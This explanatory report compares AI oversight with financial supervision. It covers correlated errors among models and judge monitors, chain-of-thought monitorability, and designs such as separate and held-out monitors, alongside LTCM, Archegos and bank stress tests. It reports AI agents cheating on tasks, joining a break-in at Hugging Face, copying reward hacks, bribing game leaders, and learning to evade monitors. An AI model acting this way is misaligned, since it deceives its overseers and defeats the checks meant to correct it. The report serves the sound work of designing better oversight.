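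The evidence for a loss shared across companies is much weaker. The OpenAI models that Guan and colleagues tested tended to be easier to monitor than other companies' models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because training pressure on their answers also affects their reasoning. If so, training has made the two companies' models less alike in this respect.

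A change unrelated to monitoring could still make models from different companies harder to monitor at the same time. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers are developing architectures that can reason at length internally, without writing the reasoning down. If most developers adopted them, monitors across the industry would lose much of the reasoning they now read, even if no developer had ever trained a model on its chain of thought.

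## Do AI systems and the AI monitors watching them fail together?

AI developers often use one model to monitor another, because models produce far more text and code than people can read. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Otherwise, the monitor may overlook the same harm as the model it is checking. A bank supervisor could have the same problem if it bought its AI from the same supplier as the banks.

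### Algorithmic monoculture

The worry about everyone relying on one algorithm predates today's AI agents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) compares this to farming, where one disease can ruin the harvest if every field holds the same crop. It also shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a ranking from an outside vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own judgement. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list.

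Suppose three people apply to two firms and only one applicant is suitable. A firm's own ranking puts that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Whenever a ranking puts the wrong person first, the other two follow in random order. If both firms rank the applicants themselves, one of them hires the suitable person 88% of the time, because the second firm often hires that person when the first does not. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85%. But neither firm would gain by going back to its own ranking alone, because its chance of hiring the suitable person would fall from 42.5% to 40.5%.

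The harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, though it leaves other models of monoculture open. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on firms competing for the same applicants, which monitors don't do. It applies to monitors only in that a second opinion is less useful if it comes from the same source as the first. The two firms also chose the same algorithm because it was more accurate, not because an overseer pushed them to.

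### How often do models make the same mistake?

A developer could avoid monoculture by using models from different companies, if the models really differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042.

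For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so even models with nothing in common would often choose the same one. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture, with other measured features held equal.

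More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. The paper estimates that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 5 points more often than two average models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 13.5 points more often on Helm. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

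Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Good models agree often simply because they are often right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers' measure, called CAPA, removes this effect:

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp).

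Here *c*obs is how often the two models would choose the same answer, given the probability each assigns to every option. The chance level, *c*exp, is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of one means complete agreement.

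For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so *c*exp is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.147 divided by 0.347, or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

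Errors in the answer key might explain part of why stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on three questions, and all models choose the right answer to those three. Two weak models both miss 20 other questions and choose the same wrong answer on a third of them, so they seem to agree on 42% of their shared errors. Two strong models both miss only three other questions and also agree on a third of those, but they seem to agree on 67% of their shared errors, even though their real mistakes are no more alike than the weak pair's.

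Both studies used models that are now old, and answers to exam questions are weak evidence of how agents behave over a long task. Still, they show that using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes.

### Judges and the models they judge

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

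In one case, a large Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama 3.1 model's. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Kim and colleagues describe how shared errors can produce this bias. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Two models, X and Y, each answer 60 correctly, including 55 of those 80. The judge accepts these 55 answers and rejects the other five correct ones. X also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 questions, and Y on four. The judge therefore scores X at 67 and Y at 59, though they are equally accurate.

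The same mechanism makes a judge underrate models more accurate than itself, because it rejects their correct answers to questions it gets wrong. This is a problem for developers who use a small, cheap model to watch a stronger one.

Similarity also matters when one model teaches another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones across 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes. This relationship became much weaker, but did not disappear, once the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two.

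### What does a second monitor add?

Suppose a group of AI agents takes 1,000 harmful actions, and a monitor catches 900 of them. The developer can choose one of three candidates as a second monitor.

| Second monitor | Harmful actions it catches on its own | Actions that both monitors miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Misses 80 of the same 100 actions | 900 | 80 |
| Equally good, with independent mistakes | 900 | 10 |
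| Weaker, with independent mistakes | 700 | 30 |

The monitor that shares most of the first one's mistakes catches only 20 more actions, although it does as well as the first when tested alone. The weaker but independent monitor catches 70 more. A developer that compared monitors only by how much each one catches alone would pick the one that adds less.

The extra monitor can also raise more false alarms. If the agents take 100,000 harmless actions as well, and each monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the second monitor could add up to 1,000 false alarms, which is a lot for 20 more catches.

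Exam results suggest how much models' mistakes can overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

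A vote among models can't correct a mistake that they all make. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models and found 160 questions, out of some 12,000, that every one of the models got wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of them did.

An AI agent and a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions may share more or fewer errors than two models answering exam questions. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they watch because both represent information in the same way, but it offers no data on how often this happens. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when users challenged models that had broken the rules of a task, the models said this was wrong less than half the time. This suggests that a monitor built on such a model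 might excuse the same behaviour in an agent, though people could reduce the risk by telling the monitor exactly what counts as cheating.

### Similar agents and different cheating rates

Many similar agents misbehaved at once in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It summarises *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

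The count alone doesn't show how far the agents' decisions depended on one another. If each agent had decided independently, with a 5% chance of joining, about 60 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. But with a 58% chance each, independent decisions would have produced about 700. The agents were in contact, so some may have followed others. Close monitoring is unlikely to have caused them to join, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring was not running.

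Models from different companies, by contrast, can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each version five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

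These rates show that the models differ considerably and that widespread cheating is avoidable. But an average doesn't reveal which scenarios caused the failures, so the rates can't establish that the models fail independently.

Suppose one model always cheats in two of 25 scenarios (8%) and never in the others, while a second always cheats in 16 (64%) and never in the others. If the first model's two scenarios are among the second's 16, the second model fails every time the first does, so replacing the first with the second in those scenarios would not help. Yet the correlation between their failures would be misleadingly low, at 0.22, because that is the highest value possible with these rates.

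Researchers would have to compare real models scenario by scenario to find out whether they fail together. There is reason to expect some overlap, because *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### When agents can see what other agents do

Publishing what an overseer knows can change how AI agents behave, as it does with people. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) tested this in 4,320 games based on a bribery experiment with people. In each game, five copies of one model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, played 15 rounds.

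Each player received ten points a round and could keep them or put them into a shared project. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, depending on the game, and divided the result equally among all five players. The group therefore earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping its own points. One player, the leader, saw everyone's contributions and could fine the others.

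The researchers told all players to maximise their own total earnings. Some leaders received no further instructions. Others were told that they were also responsible for maximising the group's earnings, and a third set were told that the group's earnings came first if the two aims conflicted.

In some games, players could also offer points to one another, including to the leader who set their fines. In others, the researchers replaced one member with a scripted free rider, which contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They ran each version with and without publication. With publication, all players could see past contributions, fines, offers to the leader and whether the leader had accepted them.

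The table gives the group's average earnings per round, first without publication and then with it. If nobody contributed and nobody paid a fine, the group would earn 50.

| Model and leader's aim | Fines only | Payments allowed | Payments and a scripted free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | 92.5 → 98.4 | 84.7 → 78.5 | 72.2 → 61.2 |
| GPT, own and group earnings | 84.8 → 88.6 | 79.7 → 78.5 | 66.7 → 58.5 |
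| GPT, group earnings first | 97.2 → 98.3 | 91.8 → 90.0 | 74.7 → 72.1 |
| Claude, own earnings | 83.3 → 81.8 | 73.7 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 58.0 |
| Claude, own and group earnings | 75.1 → 74.1 | 72.4 → 73.0 | 60.2 → 56.5 |
| Claude, group earnings first | 65.6 → 70.0 | 63.2 → 69.0 | 61.5 → 56.2 |

Publication did the most harm when one player was scripted to free ride. Earnings fell in all six cases, five of them significantly. When payments were possible but no player was scripted, the results were mixed, with one significant fall and one significant rise. Without payments, earnings were higher with publication in four of the six cases. Publication therefore seems to have lowered earnings mainly when it showed players that someone was getting away with not contributing.

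A group inevitably loses something when a free rider replaces a contributing member. The loss beyond this unavoidable amount was 11 to 17% of the group's earnings with publication and at most 9% without it.

The two models went wrong in different ways. GPT leaders were lenient towards players who paid them. Without publication or a scripted player, purely self-interested leaders fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if the free riders had offered nothing, but 1.8 if they had offered a payment. Even leaders told to put the group first were more lenient towards those who paid. GPT players had offered leaders very little, but they offered at least nine times as much when publication exposed a scripted free rider. Under two of the three kinds of leader, they also cut their contributions by about half.

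Claude players rarely offered bribes. Their leaders fined free riders, but the fines often cost the group more than the extra cooperation was worth. Under two kinds of leader, Claude players contributed less once they could see the free rider, even though it was being punished.

The effect of publication is better described as a breakdown of cooperation than as convergence. The paper reports how much players contributed, but not whether members of the same group became more alike. Different groups mostly became less alike. When payments were possible and no player was scripted, publication increased the spread of contributions across games in all six cases. With a scripted free rider, it increased the spread in four of six. Perhaps publication led some groups to cooperate fully and others to give up, or perhaps it made players react more strongly to how much the project paid.

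*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents copy one another. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The cheating rate was 33% among agents who were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted but saw no earlier work, and 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

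Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Of the agents who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An overseer that catches a cheat but leaves it visible to other agents may therefore help it spread.

### What makes models alike?

Oversight is only one of several reasons models can share errors. The clearest reason is a shared base model. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one built on a language model related to the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

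Shared data could explain why models from different companies also make similar mistakes, since many companies train on much the same public text. Goel and colleagues found signs that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make its errors differ from other models' errors, which fits this explanation. But neither they nor Kim and colleagues trained models on different data to see whether the models' errors would differ.

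Shared training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. According to CyberScoop, researchers at the AI Security Institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and blamed developers' training and alignment techniques. If so, similar techniques could give different companies' models the same flaws. Even so, the wide range in Gray Swan's results suggests that the details of training make a large difference.

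A shared monitor is the one cause of shared errors that would come from oversight itself. In the example with models X and Y, a developer that trusted the judge would release X, the model that shared more of the judge's mistakes. If several companies used the same judge to choose or train their models, those models might all become more likely to make that judge's errors. The bias that Goel and colleagues measured makes this plausible, but they did not test whether models grow more alike when developers act on the judge's scores.

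A public ranking could have a similar effect if developers trained their models to do well on it. Gray Swan makes this harder by keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But developers may still learn from their results roughly what scores well, as with the Fed's secret models.

None of these studies varied how much an overseer could see. Kim and Goel and their colleagues compared finished models. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, the leader always saw every contribution, so the experiment tested the effect of showing contributions to the other players. Vaid's experiments tested the effect of what agents saw of one another. Greater visibility might even reduce the problem of biased judges. A judge that can run a program and watch it fail relies less on its own opinion of the code, so it is less likely to accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

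## When is too little visibility the greater danger, and which designs avoid both?

Agents also converge when no overseer can see them. In 1998, 2007 and 2021, traders or lenders built up overlapping positions while each saw only part of the whole, and they discovered the overlap when they all had to sell.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund mainly for wealthy people and institutions. It looked for similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. For example, shares in Royal Dutch and Shell were claims on the income of the same business, but Shell's were relatively cheap. Such trades earn little, so LTCM borrowed heavily. At the end of August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, according to the President's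 Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). By then, its capital had fallen to $2.3 billion from $4.8 billion in January.

Most of that loss followed Russia's default on 17 August. LTCM had expected certain price gaps to narrow, but they widened together as investors everywhere rushed into the safest assets. On 23 September, fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

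About 75 firms lent to LTCM or borrowed from it against government bonds, and about 50 traded derivatives with it. Each firm knew its own trades with the fund, but the accounts LTCM sent them revealed little about its risks. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that neither these firms nor the fund's investors had effectively checked its activities as a whole. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by the US congressional auditor, found that regulators had watched individual firms and markets but failed to address the links across industries.

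Others made the same trades as LTCM despite its secrecy. MacKenzie, who interviewed many of the traders involved, found that LTCM avoided using the same firm for both halves of a trade, but rivals often worked out the other half. Their imitation created what he calls a "superportfolio" of partly overlapping positions. When some holders sold, prices moved against the rest.

LTCM could not tell from past prices how closely its trades would move together once the same few firms owned them all and needed to sell. The trades had shown correlations of 0.1 or lower over five years, and LTCM used 0.3 in its calculations to be safe. Compared with a correlation of 0.1, a correlation of 0.3 makes a portfolio of twenty equally risky trades about 50% more volatile, and a correlation of 0.7 makes it more than twice as volatile.

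Seeing a little of what rivals do can also give traders false confidence. Beunza and Stark, in *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, found that traders used models to check their own views against their rivals' positions. If enough traders overlook the same risk, everyone takes their agreement as confirmation.

A supervisor that had seen the positions of both LTCM and its imitators could have estimated how much they would have to sell in a crisis and pressed their lenders to demand more collateral. But it would also have needed a better risk model, since LTCM's lenders may have used models that showed as little risk as the fund's own. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets wanted hedge funds to publish more information, but publishing LTCM's trades would have given its imitators more to copy. The case for confidential reporting to a supervisor is therefore stronger.

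### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Several share-trading funds that chose their investments by computer lost heavily in August 2007. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of buying the previous day's worst-performing shares and betting against the best. With a plausible amount of borrowing, the strategy would have lost about 25% from 7 to 9 August and gained 24% on 10 August. A fund that held on all week would have lost about 5.5%, but many funds had cut their positions before the recovery.

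The funds studied the same historical data, and many used risk models from the same few suppliers. Competition also pushed them all to borrow more. The simulated strategy earned 0.57% a day on average in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital, up from two times.

Each manager saw only their own portfolio, and each broker only its own clients, so few people realised how crowded the strategy had become. No regulator could get the data from the funds or their lenders to measure the risk directly.

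Better information might have helped. Khandani and Lo expected another forced sale to do less damage in the near future, because traders now knew more about the size of the sector. But they pointed out that if all funds agreed to borrow less, each could gain by breaking the agreement. An overseer would therefore have needed both the data and the power to limit borrowing. A public warning without such limits might have started the rush to sell.

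This account rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo called their hypotheses tentative. Their later study of transactions data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), supports the main idea. It identified a brief wave of selling on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, and concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

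### Archegos

In March 2021, several banks discovered that they had financed the same bets for one client. The client was Archegos, the family office that managed the investor Bill Hwang's private fortune. It made many of its investments through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss. When a few of its largest holdings fell steeply, Archegos could not pay. The banks together lost about $10 billion, according to Hetzner (2021), and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

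According to Caproasia, on 24 March, the day before it defaulted, Archegos told Credit Suisse that its positions at all its banks came to $120 billion, on equity of $9 billion to $10 billion. A bank that knew only the positions it held for Archegos could not tell how many other banks would be selling the same shares if Archegos failed. A supervisor that added up the banks' figures could have warned them all.

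Credit Suisse had plenty of warning in its own records. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes the risks as "conspicuous". Archegos repeatedly exceeded its limits, and some of the bank's employees raised concerns. In 2019, after Archegos said that another bank offered better terms, Credit Suisse cut the deposit it required on new swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%. The deposit was a fixed sum, so if a $100 position doubled in value, the $7.50 deposit covered only 3.75% of it. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more but feared alienating a client from which it had earned $16 million in 2020.

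Archegos therefore only partly supports the case for greater visibility. Knowing the total might have alarmed banks that were ready to act, but Credit Suisse had failed to act on what it already knew. Hetzner reports that the bank's senior managers did not know about the exposure until the collapse.

### Hidden mortgage losses and the 2009 stress test

Lack of information did far more damage in the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Mandatory Disclosure and Financial Contagion* (Alvarez and Barlevy, 2015) quotes the economist Gary Gorton's explanation: a new index showed that bonds backed by risky American mortgages were losing value, but nobody could tell which institutions would bear the losses, so banks became afraid to deal with one another.

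Suppose a lender gets back 104 for every 100 lent to a strong bank and 60 for every 100 lent to a weak one. If one bank in five is weak and the lender cannot tell which, it expects to get back 95.2, so it refuses to lend to any of them. If a supervisor publishes the names of the weak banks, the strong ones can borrow again.

The American authorities tried something like this in 2009, when they tested 19 large financial institutions and published the result for each. They told ten to raise a total of $75 billion in capital, and nine found private investors within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Bank shares recovered, and the cost of insuring large banks' debts returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

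The recovery had other causes too. The government had already put almost $190 billion into these institutions and stood ready to provide more, and Barr agrees that this support played a big role. Still, publication seems to have been better than silence. *Stress tests and efficient stable banking* (Moreno and Takalo, 2024) quotes Timothy Geithner, who was Treasury secretary at the time. He recalled telling Fed officials who feared bank runs that investors were already assuming the worst about many banks.

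### When publishing bank results helps

If only one bank in twenty is weak, the same lender expects to get back 101.8 and will lend to all of them. Naming the weak bank would then do little for the strong ones but could start a run on it. A run can force a bank to abandon long-term investments early, which destroys some of their value.

*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) models a financial system in which publishing information about individual banks increases stability in a crisis but reduces it in normal times. A regulator should therefore publish more when conditions are bad.

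That policy is hard to follow, because investors will read publication as a sign of trouble. If the regulator knows more than they do about the state of the system, it will be tempted to stay silent a little longer. Investors then trust silence less, and a run on the whole system becomes more likely. If the regulator can credibly publish information about the system without naming banks, the model suggests a compromise in which it does so after a moderate shock and adds each bank's results after a severe one.

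Alvarez and Barlevy argue that banks fail to publish the information voluntarily because each ignores the benefit to others. A bank will keep its books closed if opening them would cost it 3 and save it 2 in cheaper funding. But if other banks have lent to it, their own lenders may also need to know whether it is sound. Forcing it to open its books would gain society 3 if doing so saved those other banks 4, but would lose society 1 if it saved them nothing.

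In Alvarez and Barlevy's main model, mandatory disclosure can help only if investors have stopped lending and losses spread strongly enough from one bank to another. If investors are still lending, secrecy is better because it lets banks share risks. But when Alvarez and Barlevy allow for bankers who misuse the money they raise, disclosure can also help while investors are still lending, because it steers them away from insolvent banks, though losses must still spread strongly enough between banks.

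Moreno and Takalo argue that, unless banks compete strongly, authorities should use precise tests only if they can deal with the weak banks those tests expose. The United States had money for this in 2009, but Europe had no clear equivalent, which may explain why its first tests revealed so little. Bouvard and colleagues note that Irish banks passed the European test of 2010, but a separate test the next year found that they needed €24 billion more capital.

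These models mainly cover whether investors will fund banks. They do not include banks becoming more alike to pass a test, so a regulator that published results in a crisis might calm investors and still encourage that convergence later.

### Eight designs compared

The fund failures and the stress tests call for different remedies. No overseer could see how far the funds' positions overlapped. Tested banks may converge because the results affect them all similarly and because the banks can predict what the test will measure. An overseer can therefore try to see more while giving agents less reason, or less opportunity, to become alike.

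| Design | What the overseer still sees | How it could prevent joint failure | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied or surprise scenarios | All positions | Agents cannot all plan around one test | Less predictable requirements | The Fed has run extra scenarios without capital consequences |
| Stress test separate from capital requirements | All positions | Banks gain less by adapting to the test | Capital reflects each bank's risks less closely | Barr proposed it; the Fed chose another course |
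| Delayed publication | All positions, without delay | Rivals have less to copy | Creditors and the public learn late | The Fed delays its meeting transcripts by five years |
| Encrypted reporting | Only totals | Everyone can see crowding, but nobody can copy a firm | The overseer cannot correct individual firms | Researchers proposed it in 2012 |
| A charge for similarity | All positions, compared across firms | Convergence becomes expensive | Needs the most data | Researchers and supervisors measure similarity without charging for it |
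| Monitors built on different models | Actions and reasoning | Monitors share fewer blind spots | More computing and false alarms | Researchers have measured overlap mainly on exam questions |
| A monitor kept out of training | Actions and reasoning | Training does not teach models to evade it | Developers cannot train on its findings | Some outside testers keep their tests private |
| Reading reasoning without training on it | Actions and reasoning | Models face less pressure to hide their intentions | Developers must correct faults in other ways | OpenAI has this policy but has had lapses |

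### Stress tests that are harder to prepare for

A surprise test can deter banks from taking extra risk even if it covers fewer kinds of risk than an announced one. Suppose there are five kinds of risk. A bank gains 1 by taking more of a risk that the test leaves out, but loses 3 if the test includes it. If the supervisor announces that it will test four of the five, every bank takes more of the fifth. If the supervisor picks two at random after the banks have chosen their positions, a bank that takes more of one risk has a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 3. That is an average loss of 0.6, so the bank does better not to take the extra risk.

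If the penalty were only 1, banks would still gain by trying. But they would have no reason to choose the same risk, so a surprise test could keep them from converging even if it didn't make individual banks safer. This works only if banks cannot quickly rearrange their holdings once they learn what the test covers.

There is evidence that banks prepare for a familiar stress-test scenario. According to Barr, some banks in the late 2010s bought cheap, short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's test, and these hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have been less useful in a test with a different kind of crisis.

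While Barr was vice chair for supervision, the Fed explored other crises, including high inflation combined with a weak economy and the failure of large trading partners outside the banking system. The results did not set capital requirements, so the Fed could find a shared weakness without raising banks' requirements. If surprise scenarios did set requirements, banks would find it harder to plan, and a cautious bank might refuse good loans, as in Leitner and Williams's model. Using surprise scenarios this way would also conflict with the Fed's new practice of inviting comments on its scenarios.

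Barr would remove the reward for preparing for the test. Today, a bank that swaps $10 billion of loans with a projected loss of 8% for loans with a projected loss of 3% can reduce its required capital by roughly $0.5 billion. Under his proposal, the buffer would be fixed, so the swap would not change it. A buffer of 2.5% would probably be enough for most tested banks other than the global giants. Giants with large trading businesses would face a further requirement linked to their trading risks.

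The Fed could then keep its models secret, change them quickly and run several scenarios, while still publishing each bank's results. But a bank that moved into riskier loans would not automatically need a larger buffer. To make up for this, Barr would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases. The proposal would weaken the incentive to converge but not remove it, because banks would still care about their published results and the fixed rules would give them all a new formula to exploit.

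### Delays, totals and charges

Publishing information late makes it less useful to imitators. *Transparency as Delayed Observability in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2024) tested delays in a simulated share market with two learning traders and 24 simpler ones. One learning trader always had to offer both to buy and to sell, while the other could choose when to trade. The researchers varied how long completed trades took to become visible during a 390-minute trading day.

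The trader with more freedom did better with short delays, and the other did better with long ones. A measure that combined the traders' average profit with how equally they shared it was highest at a delay of 300 minutes. The study did not measure whether traders became alike or failed together, and the delay affected what traders saw, not what an overseer saw. It supports the idea that a moderate amount of visibility can be best, but it does not show what delay would be right for bank data.

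Delaying publication also does little to reassure people who worry about their reputation. New members of the Fed's interest-rate committee used less dissenting language even though the transcripts would not be published for five years.

Abbe, Khandani and Lo proposed in 2012 that financial firms use encryption to calculate their combined exposures without any firm revealing its own. Suppose banks A, B and C have exposures of $20 billion, $50 billion and $50 billion to the same client. In a simple version of the method, each bank splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other banks.

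| | Kept by or sent to A | Kept by or sent to B | Kept by or sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 20 into | 71 | −38 | −13 |
| B splits 50 into | −24 | 9 | 65 |
| C splits 50 into | 12 | 83 | −45 |
| Sum that each bank publishes | 59 | 54 | 7 |

The published sums add up to 120, the total exposure, but no bank has seen another's figure. With a system like this, Archegos's banks could have learned the size of its positions without showing one another their books.

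The method protects firms less well in a small group, where two of three banks could work out the third's exposure by pooling what they know. A firm could also enter a false number, and an overseer that saw only the total would struggle to notice. The total doesn't show whether one firm holds all the exposure or a hundred hold a little each, though firms could use encryption to calculate measures of concentration too. A large total might also frighten firms into selling.

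An overseer that can see across the whole system could discourage convergence directly by charging banks for similarity. Suppose that most banks hold many property loans, and the supervisor charges 0.3% a year on any further property lending. A bank that earns 0.2% more on property loans than on its next-best choice will now lend elsewhere. A bank that is especially good at property lending and earns 0.5% more will pay the charge and carry on. The charge therefore preserves some useful specialisation, which a strict limit might not.

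Supervisors already have some of the data. Bräuning and Fillat used the Fed's loan reports to measure how similar American banks were, and European law requires supervisors to watch for too little variety in banks' models. Defining similarity is harder. Loans in two distant cities look different but may default together if both cities depend on the same industry. If the measure misses that link, banks can avoid the charge and still share the risk.

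### Monitoring AI without training against the monitor

An AI developer can reduce shared blind spots by using monitors built on different models. Monitors from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes, so the developer could plant harmful actions among an agent's work and count how many each new monitor catches that the others miss.

If a developer trains a model on the findings of all its monitors, the model may learn to evade every one of them, even if the monitors are varied. The developer can guard against this by keeping one monitor out of training. Suppose two monitors each flag 10% of a model's work, and the developer trains on the first one's findings until that monitor flags only 1%. If the second monitor now flags 2%, most of the improvement is probably real. If it still flags 9%, the model has mostly learned to evade the first monitor.

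This comparison works only if the monitors have different blind spots. If both rely on the same underlying model, the second monitor's rate may also fall to 2% when the misbehaviour has only become harder to see. The developer must also use the second monitor sparingly, because acting on its results gradually selects for misbehaviour that it misses, and the developer may eventually need a new monitor.

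Reading the chain of thought without training on it follows the same logic. When a model cheats on badly written tests, the developer fixes the tests instead of penalising the model for mentioning the cheating. Some misbehaviour may therefore persist until the developer finds its cause, and training still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning.

Of these three designs, only using different monitors directly reduces the chance that all the monitors miss the same harm. The other two help the developer notice a fault that its models share, but the developer still has to correct it.

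### Who checks a secretive overseer?

Most of these designs withhold information from someone, which weakens accountability. A bank cannot challenge a model it has never seen, and the public cannot tell whether a secret test is careless or out of date. The model by Bouvard and colleagues gives another reason to distrust secrecy, because in it a regulator that can hide bad news does so too often. By contrast, the equations in the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were public, so researchers could explain why the test had failed.

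The objection is strongest when a secret score has binding consequences. Barr's proposal partly answers it, because the test would no longer set capital requirements automatically. But if the Fed used the results to justify making one bank hold extra capital, that bank would have good reason to ask how the Fed had calculated them.

An overseer can also be accountable to someone other than those it tests. Independent reviewers could examine the current model in confidence, and the supervisor could commit to publishing it after a fixed period. The delay would protect the test only if the model had changed enough by then that the old version was of little help to banks.

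After a failure, outsiders need to find out what the overseer missed. Khandani and Lo support a proposal for a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, to study every major financial collapse. An outside evaluator could investigate AI failures in a similar way, and could also inspect a developer's private monitor before anything goes wrong. It would also need access to the training records to check for mistakes like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the systems that graded them.
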